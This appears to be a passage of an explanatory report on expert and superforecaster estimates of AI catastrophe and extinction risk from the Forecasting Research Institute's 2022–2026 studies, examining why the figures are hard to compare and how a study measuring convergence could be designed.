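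Even a long record of forecasts about rare events would not be enough to test some of these estimates. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 1,000 unrelated disasters a 0.3% chance, and another gives each 0.47%. The first expects three to happen and the second expects nearly five, a difference that luck could easily produce. It would take several thousand resolved questions to show which forecaster was closer, and the AI catastrophe question will resolve only once for each date.

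AIRO also asks its models how their estimates would change if AI improved faster than expected. Each model forecasts the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead, then re-estimates the risk assuming a score at the 75th percentile of that forecast. In September, the models' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were 1.42 times as high under this assumption, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

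According to Alexander, the institute tested AI models on this kind of "what if" question in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander in 2026 thought that the models were improving but still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is now using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to study whether AI can predict the effects of a decision. Researchers can check these predictions by reloading a saved game, changing one thing and playing on, which they can't do in the real world.

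## Whether the 2022, 2023 and 2026 figures can be compared

By mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute had published estimates of AI risk from three different sets of experts. The table lists the main estimates, all of which are medians.

| Date | Experts or concerned group | Superforecasters or skeptics | Recruitment | Outcome by 2100 | Medians | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
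| October 2022 | 30 AI experts | 88 superforecasters | Experts from an open call, superforecasters by record | AI catastrophe | 12% and 2.13% | 9.9 | 6 |
| October 2022 | 29 AI experts | 88 superforecasters | As above | AI extinction | 3% and 0.38% | 2.6 | 8 |
| April 2023 | 11 concerned | 11 skeptics | Chosen because they disagreed | Existential catastrophe | 25% and 0.10% | 24.9 | 250 |
| May 2023 | The same 11 | The same 11 | As above | Existential catastrophe | 20% and 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |
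| May to June 2026 | LEAP's experts (339 at launch) | LEAP's superforecasters (60 at launch) | Lists of prominent people, and Good Judgment's list | AI catastrophe | 5% (experts only) | | |

The last row has no gap because the institute's summaries of the 2026 survey give no superforecaster median for catastrophe.

Only the two 2023 rows show the same people answering the same question twice. The gap between the two groups' medians fell by a fifth in percentage points and by a third as a ratio. The ratio fell further because the skeptics' median is so small that even a slight rise lowers the ratio substantially. If their median had stayed at 0.10%, the ratio would have ended at 200 instead of 167, so their rise of 0.02 points accounts for two-fifths of the ratio's fall.

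Estimates also changed during the tournament. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when participants first answered in private, the AI experts' median for extinction was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the experts' median had halved to 3% and the gap between the groups had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

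Karger put little weight on this change. It passed the usual test of statistical significance, but the test assumes that forecasts are independent, and teammates had spent months reading each other's. News about AI may also have contributed, as may dropout. Half the experts left during the tournament, and if the 6% includes people who later left, some of the fall comes from their departure rather than from experts changing their minds. Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side materially moved the other, which fits the ratio between the two groups' estimates better than the gap in percentage points.

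### From 12% to 5%

Comparing the first row of the table with the last is an easy mistake, because both are about AI catastrophe by 2100. The experts' median is 12% in the first row and 5% in the last, which makes experts seem to have become much less worried. If the superforecasters had stayed at 2.13%, the gap between the groups would have shrunk from 9.9 points to 2.9, and the experts' median would now be a little over twice the superforecasters'.

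The passage of time explains almost none of the fall. If the 2022 experts thought the yearly risk was constant, removing the first four years would reduce their 12% estimate to about 11.4%.

The difference in who took part could explain much more. The tournament's experts volunteered to spend months on existential risk, while LEAP started from lists of prominent people and asked for an evening a month. Suppose that half of the experts with ties to effective altruism estimate the risk at 12% and half at 30%. Suppose also that 30% of the other experts estimate it at 1%, 50% at 5% and 20% at 12%, and that nobody changes their estimate. The table shows two invented panels of 100 experts, one with 40 members who have these ties and one with 30.

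| Estimate of AI catastrophe | First panel: 40 with ties, 60 without | Second panel: 30 with ties, 70 without |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 people | 21 people |
| 5% | 30 people | 35 people |
| 12% | 32 people | 29 people |
| 30% | 20 people | 15 people |
| **Median** | **12%** | **5%** |
| Mean | 11.5% | 9.9% |

In this example, replacing ten people in a hundred reproduces the whole fall in the median, while the mean hardly moves. The median has to jump because nobody in the example answers between 5% and 12%. Forecasters do favour round numbers, but their real answers would be more spread out, so the median would probably move less. However, the real panels may have differed more than the invented ones, because LEAP used a broader definition of ties to effective altruism for its 28% than the tournament did for its 42%.

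A change of panel can also hide a rise in people's estimates. If everyone on the second invented panel doubled their estimate, its median would be 10%, still below the first panel's 12%.

Differences between the panels may explain some of the fall in the AI estimates, because estimates of other dangers seem to have fallen as well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results, the median expert across all fields gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. LEAP's median expert gave 10%. Subtracting the AI figures leaves about 8 points in 2022 and 5 in 2026. A less worried panel would produce this pattern, because tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease. The subtraction is crude, though, because the 20% comes from all the tournament's experts and the 12% for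 AI comes only from its AI specialists.

Some experts may have become less worried since 2022, but the fall from 12% to 5% can't show how many did, or whether others became more worried.

### People, outcome and wording

The other comparisons between studies are no safer. Using the tournament's extinction figure as the starting point, experts' estimates appear to rise from 3% in 2022 to 5% in 2026. The same two surveys can show a rise or a fall, depending on which 2022 question is used. Nor do the ratios of 8 in 2022 and 250 in 2023 show that disagreement grew, because for the 2023 study the institute sought out people whose views were further apart and asked them about a different outcome.

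| Comparison | People | Outcome | Wording | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and last answers in the tournament | Same, apart from dropouts | Same | Same | A change of mind, mixed with dropout |
| Start and end of the 2023 study | Same | Same | Same | A change of mind among 22 unusual people |
| Extinction in 2022, existential catastrophe in 2023 | Skeptics from the tournament, concerned group recruited separately | Different | Different | Nothing about change |
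| Catastrophe in 2022 and 2026 | Recruited separately | Same | Nearly the same | Very little about change |
| Extinction in 2022, catastrophe in 2026 | Recruited separately | Different | Different | Nothing about change |

Even "nearly the same" wording leaves some doubt about whether the figures can be compared. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2026 survey describes the catastrophe in one place as "directly caused by AI" and in another as "AI-related." A nuclear war that began with an AI's mistake fits the second description better than the first.

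The context of the question differed too. LEAP's members also gave estimates assuming slow and rapid AI progress, which may have affected the estimate they gave without either assumption. Tournament participants were shown a list of earlier estimates and had spent months arguing.

Comparisons within a single survey don't have these problems. In 2022 the AI experts and superforecasters answered the same questions over the same months, so the eightfold gap in their extinction estimates is a real difference between the two groups. Likewise, LEAP's experts really did give a much higher risk for rapid progress than for slow progress.

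### Whether anyone has answered the extinction question again

Since 2022, the institute has asked about AI extinction only in small groups that it selected for their views. In its 2024 study of informative forecasting questions, seven skeptical superforecasters gave a mean estimate of 0.94% for 2100, and 11 concerned experts gave 16.8%. These are means from people at the two ends of the debate, so they shouldn't be compared with the tournament's medians.

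LEAP's ninth survey asked about catastrophe, not extinction, and no broad group of experts or superforecasters appears to have answered the tournament's extinction question again.

In a discussion beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a member of the research team said the institute usually studies risk in separate projects so that it can bring in people who know the particular danger well. This probably improves the individual answers, but it also means that different people answer almost every time the subject comes up.

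Some tournament participants can be tracked into the 2023 and 2024 studies, but not into LEAP. All 11 skeptics in the 2023 study had taken part in the tournament, and most of them went on to the 2024 study. Both the tournament and LEAP found superforecasters through Good Judgment, so some people probably took part in both. The institute presumably has the records to say how many did and to compare their answers, but it does not appear to have done either.

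### Percentages and odds

The form of a question can change people's estimates far more than the differences between these definitions do. The clearest example is the institute's survey of the public, which recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The participants were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams. After they had seen the true probabilities of some rare events, their median for AI extinction by 2100 fell from 2% to one in 30 million, and their median for extinction from any cause from 5% to one in 15 million.

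In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a one-in-30-million chance amounts to about 270.

The second round also asked for odds ("1 in X") instead of percentages. Because the examples were introduced at the same time, the experiment can't show which change mattered. In a follow-up without the least likely events, the institute found that some people were choosing the lowest number offered.

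*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes similar problems in earlier surveys. Two surveys by a researcher named Greenberg used the same question wording and each had more than 200 participants, but the median was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other. Greenberg's participants chose from 18 options, six of them below 1%, whereas another research team's options went no lower than 1%.

Readers of the tournament announcement disagreed about the cause. One thought that odds alone would lower people's answers, because people usually see odds used for things like lotteries and percentages for things like elections. Another expected the examples of rare events to matter more, and suggested showing some people rare events in percentages and others ordinary events in odds to help separate the two explanations.

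The lower answers are not obviously better, because the examples may have replaced one misleading hint with another. Both groups in the tournament put the risk of extinction from natural hazards such as asteroids at about 0.004%, or one in 25,000, by 2100. The public's revised figure for extinction from all causes, including nuclear war, was about 600 times lower than that.

It is unclear how much this applies to trained forecasters. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts, who mostly had settled views before the tournament, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. The reader who had raised the problem agreed but said a much smaller effect could still be enormous. In the reader's hypothetical example, asking for odds would lower superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by 10,000. Applied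 to the tournament's medians, those factors would reduce the superforecasters' 0.38% to 0.00038% and the experts' 3% to 0.0003%, so the experts' median would no longer be higher.

There is no evidence for factors that large, and there is some evidence against them. The superforecasters answered in percentages and still put AI extinction by 2030 at one in a million, so the format did not stop them from giving tiny numbers. The AI experts went down to 0.02% for the same date. However, the institute does not appear to have published the same test on either group. A member of LEAP's research team said in late 2025 that the panel's surveys included tests of framing and that the results would follow.

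Karger described testing which format works best by asking about rare events whose true frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Pavel Atanasov, who worked with Karger and Tetlock on *Improving judgments of existential risk*, was leading an experiment on low probabilities in 2024. Early answers from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate forecasts than others. A reader replying to the institute's plan to *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* proposed recalculating the tournament's results, giving less weight to people who handle small probabilities badly.

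If giving estimates as percentages inflates both groups' figures tenfold, the ratio of 8 between them is still right, but the true difference is about a quarter of a percentage point instead of 2.6 points.

### Ignorance expressed as a probability

Some critics think a single probability is the wrong way to express what people know about AI extinction, whatever the format. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that the uncertainty is mostly ignorance rather than chance. ("P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability that AI ends in disaster.) Lohn compares it to rolling a die when only three sides are visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so the evidence supports a "belief" of one in six that a star will come up. The three hidden sides could also have stars,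 so the "plausibility" of a star is four in six. Someone who had to give a single probability might say one in three, which wouldn't show that they had seen only half the die.

Lohn proposes describing a person's view of AI with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance. The person's probability of catastrophe is then *C*/(*C* + *N*). The table shows how this could reproduce the 250-fold gap at the start of the 2023 study.

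| | Skeptic group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of catastrophe (belief) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 0.4995 | 0.0015 |
| Ignorance | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Probability | 0.1% | 25% |
| Plausibility of catastrophe | 50.05% | 99.85% |

With these numbers, the groups agree completely about the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against one and about how much they know. Lohn invented the numbers to show that this is possible, but thinks the concerned group probably did see more evidence for catastrophe, judging by its arguments. The brief also calls the 25% an estimate of extinction, although the 2023 outcome included a collapse that some people survive. This is an easy mistake to make, and it can make figures from different studies look comparable.

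The method also has problems when it combines several people's views. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are undecided about the rest, their combined belief is 32%. If they assign the rest to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for combining them. Lohn acknowledges that the results can be strange, and that people have had more practice at estimating probabilities than at estimating belief or plausibility. Lohn recommends still asking for a probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

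The economist and columnist Tim Harford raised a different objection in October 2026. Tetlock had made forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) points out that this is not much use when the forecast is that everyone will die. Even an accurate number may miss what matters, as in Harford's example of a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power without asking whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops. He doubts that exchanging estimates of doom is a good way to begin a serious discussion of how to regulate AI.

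Tetlock has conceded part of this. Critics led by Nassim Taleb, a writer on extreme risks, attacked superforecasting as a way to estimate such risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that this had never been its purpose. The research was meant to help intelligence analysts, so it needed questions that would resolve quickly. The researchers rewarded people for spotting real events without raising many false alarms, whereas Taleb would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a disaster. People selected for their skill at the former may not be the best guides to extreme risks.

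Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace the claim that a unique event can't have a probability to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. They counter it with the view that every event is unique in some way, depending on what one groups it with. They also show that people can learn to forecast one-off political events more accurately, but the researchers could check the outcomes of those events.

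Karger makes a more modest case for the numbers, which is that people who argue about AI policy already rely on some estimate of the risk, usually without stating it, and giving a number makes their starting points clear. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she had to be an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at perhaps 15%. Without that number, listeners would have assumed she had few worries. Her estimate is five times the median among the tournament's AI experts.

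This is a good reason to ask for probabilities even if both groups are badly wrong about the danger, but only if a given probability means roughly the same thing to different people and in different years.

### A study that could measure convergence

A proper test would require asking the same experts and superforecasters the tournament's catastrophe and extinction questions, word for word, at least twice. Economists have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s, and Karger cites these surveys as a model for tracking beliefs about existential risk.

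LEAP could provide most of the data needed to track how these estimates change. The Forecasting Research Institute has already repeated one of its questions, on AI's effect on society, and in the ninth survey both superforecasters and experts answered a question on catastrophe for the first time. The institute would need to add the extinction question and ask both the catastrophe and extinction questions again before the panel's planned three years end in mid-2028. It should report the change among people who answered both times separately from the answers of people who joined or left, and give both groups' medians each time.

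The panel is probably large enough to detect a fall in the ratio from 8 to below 6. With 200 experts and 55 superforecasters answering twice, the average changes on a logarithmic scale would be precise enough for this even if each person's answers varied randomly by a factor of about three between rounds.

LEAP can't show how estimates have changed since 2022, because it began in 2025. To find out, the institute would have to ask the tournament's 169 participants the original questions again. Many would decline, but answers from even 20 AI experts and 50 superforecasters would show whether people who gave an estimate before ChatGPT have changed it.

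The institute could randomly assign half the participants to discuss the question with someone from the other group before answering again, while the rest only followed the news. That would separate the effect of argument from the effect of events, which the 2023 study could not do. The institute could also randomly assign half of each group to answer in odds in every round, which would show whether the format changes experts' and superforecasters' estimates by the same factor.
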